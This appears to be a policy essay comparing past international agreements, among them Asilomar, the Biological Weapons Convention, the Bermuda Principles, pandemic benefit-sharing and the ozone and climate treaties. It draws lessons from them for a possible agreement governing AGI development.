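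In 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found an easy way to copy foreign DNA inside bacteria, so a problem that had concerned one laboratory now concerned the whole field. In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others asked researchers to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted they had hardly any data on the danger. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work in the field, to set up an advisory committee, and they called an international meeting.

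About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They disagreed about how dangerous most experiments were, but a proposal to match the precautions to the estimated risk allowed work to restart before they had settled the argument. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner suggested making the bacteria themselves one of the barriers, by weakening them so that they would die outside the laboratory.

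The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful practices, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment ranged from EK1, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a crippled strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in animals. EK2 required that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. Researchers copying random pieces of primate DNA could use either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, so stricter physical containment could compensate for weaker biological containment. A few experiments remained forbidden, including any with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

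The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, as tests suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. In one set of experiments, most mice given bacteria carrying a virus's DNA stayed uninfected. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA work needed no special precautions.

### Why it held, and what the scientists left out

No researcher is known to have broken the 1974 pause, even though it was only a request in a letter. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The field was small, its members knew each other, and nearly all of them relied on public grants. Cohen supplied the loop of DNA that many laboratories needed for the work, and he asked recipients to promise not to use it for the risky experiments. Scientists also gave up little by complying. The pause covered a few types of experiment for about seven months, and those who waited lost some time but no customers.

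Commercialization had already begun. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. The NIH guidelines applied only to institutions it funded, so companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977, during a race to copy the insulin gene, even a university team in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started again.

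Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in public institutions should agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field. By that standard it is late for AI, because the leading developers are companies with large revenues to lose. No common funder can restrain them by withholding money, as the NIH could with its grantees. The closest substitute is probably control over the supply of advanced chips.

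The Asilomar organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. That made agreement easier, but the safety code for civilian laboratories did not address states that wanted dangerous organisms. Soviet biologists attended the conference while their government was secretly starting to use the new genetics for weapons.

The public also had no say in the moratorium. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted it. The following year, Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work for several months. The council appointed a board of residents with no relevant expertise, who heard from both sides and decided that the research could go ahead with some safeguards beyond the NIH's. The council turned this decision into law in 1977. Cambridge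 later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

One city's experience is weak evidence, but its residents, like most people in the AGI race, were exposed to a risk that somebody else had chosen. They accepted the risk after having the chance to refuse it, and they set modest conditions.

### A ban without inspectors

Governments seemed to have dealt with biological weapons separately. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference.

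Article I bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or peaceful justification. It also bans weapons and equipment for delivering them. Because the ban is based on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972. The disadvantage is that an inspector who finds a tank of anthrax still has to work out what it is for.

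The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and American officials thought biological weapons added so little to a nuclear arsenal that cheating would not matter much. Inspection would also have been difficult, because the equipment for growing a weapon can also grow a vaccine, and a country can destroy its stock and regrow it from a single vial. The bookkeeping that the IAEA uses for plutonium would be useless. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

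The Soviet programme grew rapidly after the country signed the treaty. In 1974, the government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation that hid much of the work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists tried to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, something Berg's letter had asked researchers not to do. Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. If the Americans were not, the treaty had left the Soviet Union with a weapon its main rival no longer had.

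In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials could not prove otherwise. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues did not map the victims until after the Soviet collapse, when they found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

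Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and conclude that relying on countries' own reports undermined the BWC. Inspections might not have caught everything, as Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed, but inspectors who knew where to go could learn a good deal. After Pasechnik's defection, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive, even though their hosts evaded many questions.

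In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol to add checks. By 2001, the draft required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept random visits to them, and allow investigations when another member raised a suspicion. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger defence secrets. Wasil and colleagues also note the American concern about proprietary information, which the drug industry shared.

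The American technical objection to visits was reasonable, because a plant can clean a fermenter before visitors arrive. The argument about trade secrets was weaker, because chemical companies had already accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Weeks after the United States raised these objections, the *New York Times* revealed that it had been running secret projects on defence against biological weapons, including a test version of a Soviet germ bomblet. The US government said the projects were legal. Visits might have helped to show that they were, or might have started the arguments that American officials wanted to avoid.

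The two treaties' institutions now differ greatly in size. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500 staff and a regular budget of €85.1 million for 2024, with €87.6 million proposed for 2025 (OPCW, 2024). The BWC has a support unit of about four people. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The European Union has given the BWC more than €14 million in extra support since 2006, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, but most of it pays for training and equipment in developing countries.

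Even the chemical inspectors are short of money, though they still carry out more than 200 industrial inspections a year. India's *Agenda 10(e)*, a statement to the OPCW's executive council, objects to a draft budget that would cut these inspections from 241 a year to 210 in 2026.

Despite all this, few countries have built biological weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie's series of reports from the current talks, gives the convention much of the credit. The convention certainly made the weapons disreputable, but most armed forces already had little use for them because they are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the side that releases them. Superintelligence would not deter generals in the same way, so a ban that relied on honour alone would be under far more strain.

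### Where the talks on compliance stand

The BWC's members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance, scientific advice, and help for countries that want to use biology peacefully. The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the results in 2027.

In December 2025, the group's members had agreed on about half of its draft report, according to CBW Events. By the end of August 2026, they had agreed on 93.5% of it, either formally or in private consultations, as Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That included nearly all the text on what future talks about verification might cover.

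The percentage overstates the result, though. The group works by consensus, and any country can still abandon text it has accepted if the whole report fails. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm wording that their own diplomats had agreed in private. The unfinished parts are also some of the hardest. Members disagree about whether the bodies they create must decide by consensus and how much power to give their annual meeting. Iran and Russia have objected repeatedly at recent sessions, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" verification.

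Even if fully agreed in December, the draft would create one body to advise on new science and another to organise assistance, but no inspectors. A further working group would continue to discuss verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that failure could make the whole process implode and take them back to where they were in 2021.

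Much of the remaining trouble is about sharing. Article X of the convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some countries want easier access to them, while others insist on their right to block exports that could help someone make a weapon. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. Exporting countries have resisted this for decades, and they have a point, since the exporter may know something about the buyer that it cannot reveal.

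Negotiations over funding have followed the same pattern. India reminded the August session that members had first discussed paying for assistance with compulsory contributions, and had moved to voluntary ones to win consensus. The Netherlands wanted to let non-member donors, such as the European Union, contribute, and said that if the EU could not pay, it probably would not pay separately either. The United States objected to allowing non-member donors the next day.

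Some delegates have begun to wonder whether negotiations would be easier in another forum. The obvious candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. It contains no promise of assistance like Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance assistance against security. But many developing countries joined for that promise, so they would have little reason to agree to the change.

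### The Bermuda Principles

Scientists in the Human Genome Project found it easier to share data, at least with one another. The project was a publicly funded effort by laboratories in several countries to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. By the mid-1990s, companies were applying for patents on gene fragments, and the project's leaders worried that private owners would control the basic data.

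Scientists sequencing the human genome met in Bermuda in February 1996. John Sulston, who ran the main British laboratory, and his American colleague Robert Waterston argued for publishing all the data as the machines produced it. The group agreed that laboratories should automatically release any assembled stretch of DNA sequence longer than 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours, and that anyone could use the data for free. This went against the usual practice in the field, which was to keep data private until publishing a paper.

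Speed mattered because of patent law. An inventor can patent only something new, so once a sequence was public, nobody could patent the sequence itself. A company could still patent a particular use for a gene, such as a diagnostic test.

The principles worked for some of the same reasons as the 1974 pause. A few large laboratories did most of the sequencing, and a few funders, mainly the NIH and Britain's Wellcome Trust, paid for it. The funders wanted the data released and could choose whom to support. The public project also had a visible opponent in Celera, a company Craig Venter launched in 1998 that planned to sequence the genome faster and sell access to its database. Celera could use the public project's data without letting the project use its own, but its database lost value every day because there was a free alternative. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

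The economist Heidi Williams measured the value of openness in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) by comparing genes that were always public with genes that Celera sequenced first and held under its own licence terms until the public project sequenced them too. The Celera genes had 20 to 30% less later research and product development, even though the restrictions lasted two years at most.

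The Bermuda Principles did not end private claims. By 2005, American patents covered nearly a fifth of human genes, and companies could patent naturally occurring DNA until the Supreme Court stopped them in 2013. Free data also helped some people more than others, since a well-equipped company in Boston could do much more with the genome than a hospital in Lagos. This hardly mattered while the data came from wealthy laboratories that expected to use everyone else's, but it became much more important when a poorer country provided the material and a foreign company sold the product.

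Human genome data also posed little danger to anyone, unlike a virus or an open-weight AI model, so it was comparatively easy to publish.

### Indonesia withholds its viruses

Since 1952, countries had sent influenza samples free of charge to a network of laboratories under the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the virus was changing, chose strains for vaccines and passed them to manufacturers, who sold the vaccine to whoever could pay.

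By early 2007, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesian officials had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample without asking them. Wealthy governments had already signed contracts to get vaccine in a pandemic, and the world's factories could not have made nearly enough for everyone. Indonesia was therefore helping to produce a vaccine that its own people would probably not receive in time. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples and said Indonesia would resume only if it was assured access to vaccines.

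She based this on the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, which recognises each country's rights over its genetic resources. Her officials also made the simpler complaint that the laboratories had not followed the WHO's own 2005 guidance, which told them to get the country's permission before passing its samples on. Endang Sedyaningsih and colleagues set this out in *Towards Mutual Trust, Transparency and Equity in Virus Sharing Mechanism* (2008).

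Supari's critics said that she was gambling with everyone's lives, and they were right about the danger. Without fresh samples, scientists might not notice that H5N1 had started to spread easily between people, and Indonesians would have been among the first to die. But Indonesia had supplied its viruses for years under the old system without any guarantee in return, and governments negotiated seriously about a new system only after the samples stopped. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic in the meantime, so nobody found out how much harm the refusal could have done.

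A different influenza virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009, during the negotiations. Wealthy countries bought most of the early vaccine. Some promised to donate 10% of theirs, but delayed until they had protected more of their own people. The WHO eventually delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst had passed, which was roughly what Indonesia had expected from relying on goodwill.

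### From influenza to all pandemics

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers had to sign a contract with the WHO to receive them. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as doses are produced, reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, donate or reserve antiviral drugs in a similar way, or license its technology to others. Companies that use the virus-sharing network also pay it a combined $28 million a year, about half of its running costs.

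This improved on the old arrangement, under which the WHO had to ask for donations during the 2009 emergency, when every government wanted the same doses. Under the framework, a company makes its promise in advance, in return for something it needs now. Nobody has tested those contracts in a pandemic, and a government might still forbid a factory on its territory to export. The framework also covers only influenza, and it focuses on physical samples, although scientists were already learning to rebuild viruses from published genetic sequences when it was written.

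Covid-19 exposed both gaps. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna finished designing its vaccine within days, without a sample of the virus. Everyone benefited from the speed, but no contract required anyone to share the vaccine. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant that November, other governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa.

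The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. Members approved it in committee in May 2025, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions, and adopted it by consensus the next day. The United States, which had announced that it was leaving the WHO, took no part. Under Article 12, countries would rapidly share pathogens that could cause a pandemic, along with their genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least 10% of its output and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the supplies according to need.

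Factories made roughly 11 billion doses of Covid vaccine in 2021. If every manufacturer had taken part on these terms, the WHO would have received about 2.2 billion doses, at least 1.1 billion of them donated. COVAX, the international scheme that relied on donations and late purchases, did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022. Twenty per cent would be much less than poorer countries' share of the world's population, but a fifth of the first doses would be worth more to them than a larger share a year later.

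For now, the 20% does not apply to anyone. Members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and no country can sign or ratify the agreement until members finish it (Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). They missed their May 2026 deadline and extended it by a year. After another round of negotiations ended in November, the WHO announced that members still intended to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

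The main dispute is how binding the return should be. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival plans from the African countries and the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories, existing databases of genetic sequences and legally binding contracts. They differ over where the material and data should be kept, who can use them and on what conditions, and when users' obligations begin. More than 80 countries, many of them African, want to write complete standard contracts into the annex. The alternative is to set minimum terms there and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later.

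Anonymity is just as important. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Open databases are quick and convenient for researchers, as they were in January 2020. But the WHO cannot hold a company to a contract if it does not know that the company used the data. A developing country would then have to share its sequences immediately, with no guarantee of getting vaccines later.

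The September round ended without consensus on which pathogens the system would cover or which laboratories and databases would take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. He writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries. People who expect another pandemic soon may see more reason to hurry. But delay is rational for a country whose main bargaining power is its signature, because once it has signed and shared its data, it has little left to withhold.

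A country that makes parts for the advanced chips used for AI could stop supplying them, much as Indonesia stopped sending samples. Writers cannot withdraw books that are already in the training data, and a country that only bears the risk has nothing to withhold. If AI developers promise such countries a share of the benefits, the countries would be wise to ask for a contract with a fixed percentage before the technology arrives. The Pandemic Agreement suggests that governments can agree on the percentage fairly quickly but may take years to negotiate the contract.

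## Why did the ozone treaty work better than the climate treaties?

A country benefits from the ozone layer and a stable climate whether or not it helps protect them, so each government would prefer the others to pay. Governments overcame this problem for ozone. Every country has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Nearly every country also joined the climate treaties, but greenhouse gas emissions remain at around record levels.

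### Why countries leave the work to others

No world government can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett modelled this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

A simple version has ten identical countries. Acting, for example by closing polluting factories, costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country that acted alone would end up 7 worse off, so none acts. If all ten acted, each would get a benefit of 30 at a cost of 10 and end up 20 better off.

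Now suppose some of the countries sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group. Each action costs 10 and brings the *k* members a total benefit of 3*k*. They act if 3*k* is at least 10, so they need at least four members.

| Countries that act | Net gain to each of them | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | no outsiders |

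A treaty with four members is stable. If one left, the other three would together gain only 9 from each action and would stop acting, so the country that left would lose its net gain of 2. But a fifth member would leave, because it nets 5 inside the treaty and would get 12 outside it without acting, while the other four kept acting. The treaty therefore ends up with four members that net 2 each and six outsiders that get 12 each. The total gain is 80, compared with 200 if all ten countries had acted.

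Higher stakes make this worse. If each action gives every country 6 instead of 3, two countries are enough to make acting worthwhile, so the stable treaty has only two members and produces a net gain of 100 out of a possible 500. If each action gives only 1.2, nine countries join and produce 18 out of a possible 20, so cooperation is nearly complete but there is little to gain from it. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) explains this pattern by the difficulty of punishing free-riders. When countries have more to gain by free-riding, deterring them takes a harsher penalty, but harsh penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat is hard to believe.

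The theory seems too pessimistic. Karp (2018) cites a list of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements, and Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, puts their average membership at 25 countries. One explanation, which Harstad offers, is that if an important country stays out, the others may sign only a short-term agreement while they wait for it to return. A short-term agreement discourages members from investing in clean technology, because whoever has more of it will have to make larger cuts in the next round. The absent country would also suffer from the lower investment, which gives it a reason to join.

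Barrett thinks many treaties get full membership because they require very little. The Montreal Protocol is the main exception, because it required a lot and still got full membership.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed the sums

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It could take effect only after at least 11 members that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so nobody had to start cutting before most of the large users had joined.

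**Trade limits.** From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members. Later bans covered exports to non-members and imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Suppose an outsider in the example loses 2 for every member that stops trading with it. Once four countries have joined, a fifth would lose 8 by staying out but only 7 by joining, because it gives up 10 and gets 3 back from its own action. So it joins. The sixth would then lose 10 by staying out, so it joins too, and this continues until all ten are members with 20 each.

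Trade sanctions often fail because the countries imposing them lose trade too. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to ban CFC trade with non-members was believable because members already worried about "leakage", the movement of CFC production to countries outside the treaty. Stopping the trade protected their own industries. The treaty also exempted any non-member that could show it was obeying the limits, so the ban applied only to free-riders.

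Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to comply. Waiting lowered their costs, because they could buy substitutes that richer countries had already developed. That was not enough to persuade China and India to join, because they had used very little but expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators. In 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on its governing committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in spending.

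Members can gain by paying an outsider to act. In the example, the outsider would act for slightly more than 7, and its action would bring the four members a total of 12. But Barrett points out that payments alone do not remove free-riding, because each rich country would rather let the others pay. In his view, the payments mainly shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts in poorer ones. The payments also helped make the threat of trade sanctions fair. Without the fund, rich countries would have been punishing poor countries for failing to fix a problem that the poor countries had hardly caused.

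The ozone treaty's demands were modest when countries joined and grew stricter later. At first, members only had to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Panels of scientists and engineers then reported regularly on the damage and the alternatives, and members tightened the limits. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Members can speed up the treaty's schedule for chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those that voted against it. By the time the demands became severe, countries had already invested in alternatives and would have lost trade by leaving.

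**Substitutes.** DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It publicly backed international limits in 1986, when it had a good chance of leading the market for replacements. A cheap substitute can remove the free-riding problem. If the cost of acting in the example fell from 10 to 2, every country would act without a treaty, because it would get back 3 from its own action.

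The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion, and that the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country acted. This made the diplomats' problem unusually easy, though they still deserve credit for the treaty.

The treaty's members have also dealt with violations. In 1995, Russia announced that it would miss the deadline for CFCs. Barrett recounts that other members implicitly threatened to restrict its trade, which worked. Donors also helped pay to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one type of CFC had been rising for several years, although all production should have ended by 2010. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Researchers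 could detect the violation from air samples, without entering a factory.

The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty has also helped the climate, because CFCs trap heat. EarthSky cites a study that puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

### What became of the Kyoto targets

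Governments began work on climate change with a principle about fairness. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Rich countries would act first because they had produced most human greenhouse gas emissions and had more money.

The ozone treaty also treated rich and poor countries differently, but only in their timetables and who paid; all of them had to meet the same final limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets, averaging about 5% below their 1990 emissions over 2008 to 2012, but gave developing countries neither limits nor a schedule for accepting them. Developing countries had a strong moral case for this, since many of their people had no electricity. But the exemption also meant that factories could move to countries without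 limits, and that China could become the largest emitter without breaking any promise.

The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty like the Kyoto Protocol. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998, but President Bush rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The protocol took effect without the United States in 2005.

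Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus a 30% penalty, in the next period. But the penalty mattered only if the country accepted a second target, which it could avoid by leaving the treaty. Canada, whose emissions were well above their 1990 level, left in 2012. Japan and Russia stayed but refused new targets. The amendment setting the second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, took effect on the last day of 2020.

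*Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998) warned that the treaty might not achieve even the cuts it promised. Barrett thought the negotiators should have asked what they could enforce before arguing about targets. The countries that remained bound by their first-round targets met them, some by buying credits from abroad. Much of the reduction came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry in the early 1990s, before negotiations on the protocol began. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990.

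Copying Montreal's trade bans in a climate treaty would have been difficult. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) observes that ozone loss and climate change both involve gases that stay in the air for a very long time, and that no country can solve either problem alone. But Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, stresses that a much broader set of activities causes climate change. Making almost anything produces greenhouse gases. Barrett adds that it would be virtually impossible to work out the emissions from making every traded product, and that sanctions broad enough to matter could endanger the whole trading system.

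### Paris and the gap between promises and policies

The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead lets each country write its own pledge. Every five years the country submits a new one, which is supposed to be stronger. Other governments review its progress, but there is no penalty for missing its pledge. Nearly every country joined, and the agreement is close to what Barrett had called a "broad but shallow" treaty.

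The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. It left again on 27 January 2026, according to its formal notice of withdrawal, *United States of America* (United Nations, 2025). A second notice with the same title (United Nations, 2026) sets its departure from the 1992 climate convention for 27 February 2027. The country is also leaving the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the scientific body that some people want to copy for AI.

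The US government sent no delegation to this year's climate conference, for the second year running. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* describes Democratic politicians who attended to promise that the country would return. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who was among them, acknowledged that Democrats had told partners after Trump's first term that the US would not leave again. Because climate change is a century-long problem, a country that can leave and rejoin every four years is a poor partner in dealing with it.

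The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with what the temperature goals require, and its October 2026 report concludes that the world will exceed 1.5°C of warming. The remaining aim is to exceed it by as little as possible and come back down. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), emissions would have to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, but the pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%, if countries fully implement them. The shortfall in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to the UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which is more than a quarter of the 58.4 billion tonnes that the world emitted in 2025. Even staying below 2°C would require 6 billion tonnes of cuts beyond the pledges.

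Warming will reach about 2.8°C by 2100 if governments keep to their current policies, or 2.6°C if they carry out their pledges. A year earlier, the estimate with pledges carried out was 2.3 to 2.5°C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. On current policies, only six G20 members are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets.

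Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP expected in 2015, and renewable capacity as a whole three times faster. UNEP also looked at more than 220 evaluations of climate policies and found that carbon taxes and emissions trading had typically cut emissions by 5 to 13%. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without Paris. But cheap solar panels have made it cheaper to cut emissions, much as substitutes for CFCs made it cheaper to protect the ozone layer, and that has probably done more to change governments' behaviour than the review of pledges.

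The 2026 conference, COP31, ended in Antalya on 22 November, two days late and without its planned political agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the "Antalya pact" because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the Third World Network, blames the EU and says that many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its faults. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* gives a third account, from Turkish sources, in which Saudi Arabia accepted a mention of fossil fuels and the EU then objected to provisions on trade.

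The procedure for climate talks made failure easy, whoever was to blame. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus, and a few governments can block a decision that almost everyone else supports. The ozone treaty lets members tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, so a few governments can't block those changes.

### What rich countries promised to pay

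In 2009, rich countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $115.9 billion in 2022, the first year the total passed the target. Most of the public money came as loans. Oxfam counted only the value of the help after repayments, left out money with little connection to climate change, and put the 2022 figure at no more than $35 billion.

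At the 2024 conference in Baku, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. It is too early to know whether donors will meet the goal, but the start has been poor. The United States cancelled about $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, the largest climate fund, according to Argus Media's *US exits UN climate change bodies, climate fund* (2026). It also gave up its seat on the fund's board in January 2026 (Green Climate Fund, 2026).

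Governments promised in 2025 to triple the money for adaptation, such as flood defences, by 2035. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that negotiators in Antalya could not agree on what amount to triple or on how to track progress.

The Multilateral Fund for ozone had a much easier job. In more than thirty years it has spent less than a twelfth of the $100 billion promised for climate finance each year. It also covers a specific cost that officials can calculate, such as the difference between building a refrigerator factory with CFCs and without them. Each donor has an assessed share, so everyone knows who is behind. Climate finance has no agreed definition of what counts and no national shares of the total, so when the 2020 target was missed, every donor could say that the others should have given more.

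### Clubs that penalise outsiders

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to bring Montreal's trade penalty to climate policy. Countries would form a club whose members all charged at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Because the tariff is meant to encourage countries to join, it does not need to match the damage each import causes, so members would not have to calculate the emissions behind each product.

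Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club that made substantial cuts was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to get most regions to join. When he raised the carbon price to $100, the club lost members because staying outside and paying the tariff became cheaper than belonging.

The fairness objection is that a club requires the same carbon price of Mozambique as of Germany, though Mozambique is far poorer and has emitted very little. It also lets members write rules for countries that had no say in them. Barrett makes a related point about sanctions in general: some countries may damage the environment but have little interest in protecting it, and it is hard to justify forcing them to pay for other people's priorities.

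The EU's carbon border charge has already caused this argument. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser, whose emissions are easier to estimate than those of most goods. It is meant to stop production from moving abroad, and the EU has not formed a club. Chatterjee and Kung list the charge among the main grievances of developing countries in Antalya. A fairer version would give poorer members a lower carbon price, more time and a share of the revenue. That would be close to the Montreal Protocol's approach, but governments would have to agree on it before the tariffs took effect, while the countries that need the help could still refuse to join.

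### Which treaty would an AGI agreement resemble?

The supply side of AI resembles that of CFCs. A few companies can train the most capable models, just as a fairly small group of chemical companies made CFCs. The AI companies depend on scarce advanced chips, so governments would not have to regulate every business in the economy. Fear of leakage could also help, because a country that slowed its own developers would have a selfish reason to stop them, or their chips, from moving to a country that had not slowed its own.

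Financially, AI looks more like climate than ozone. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it expected to sell the replacements. Anthropic's revenue comes overwhelmingly from the kind of product an agreement would restrain, and governments expect AGI to bring far more. General AI systems also have no ready substitute. Specialised systems could provide some of the medical and scientific benefits, but a company that gave up general systems would give up most of the market it hopes to win. The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a method of building AGI safely at little extra cost. If researchers found one, many developers would adopt it without much pressure, which is a good reason to fund the search.

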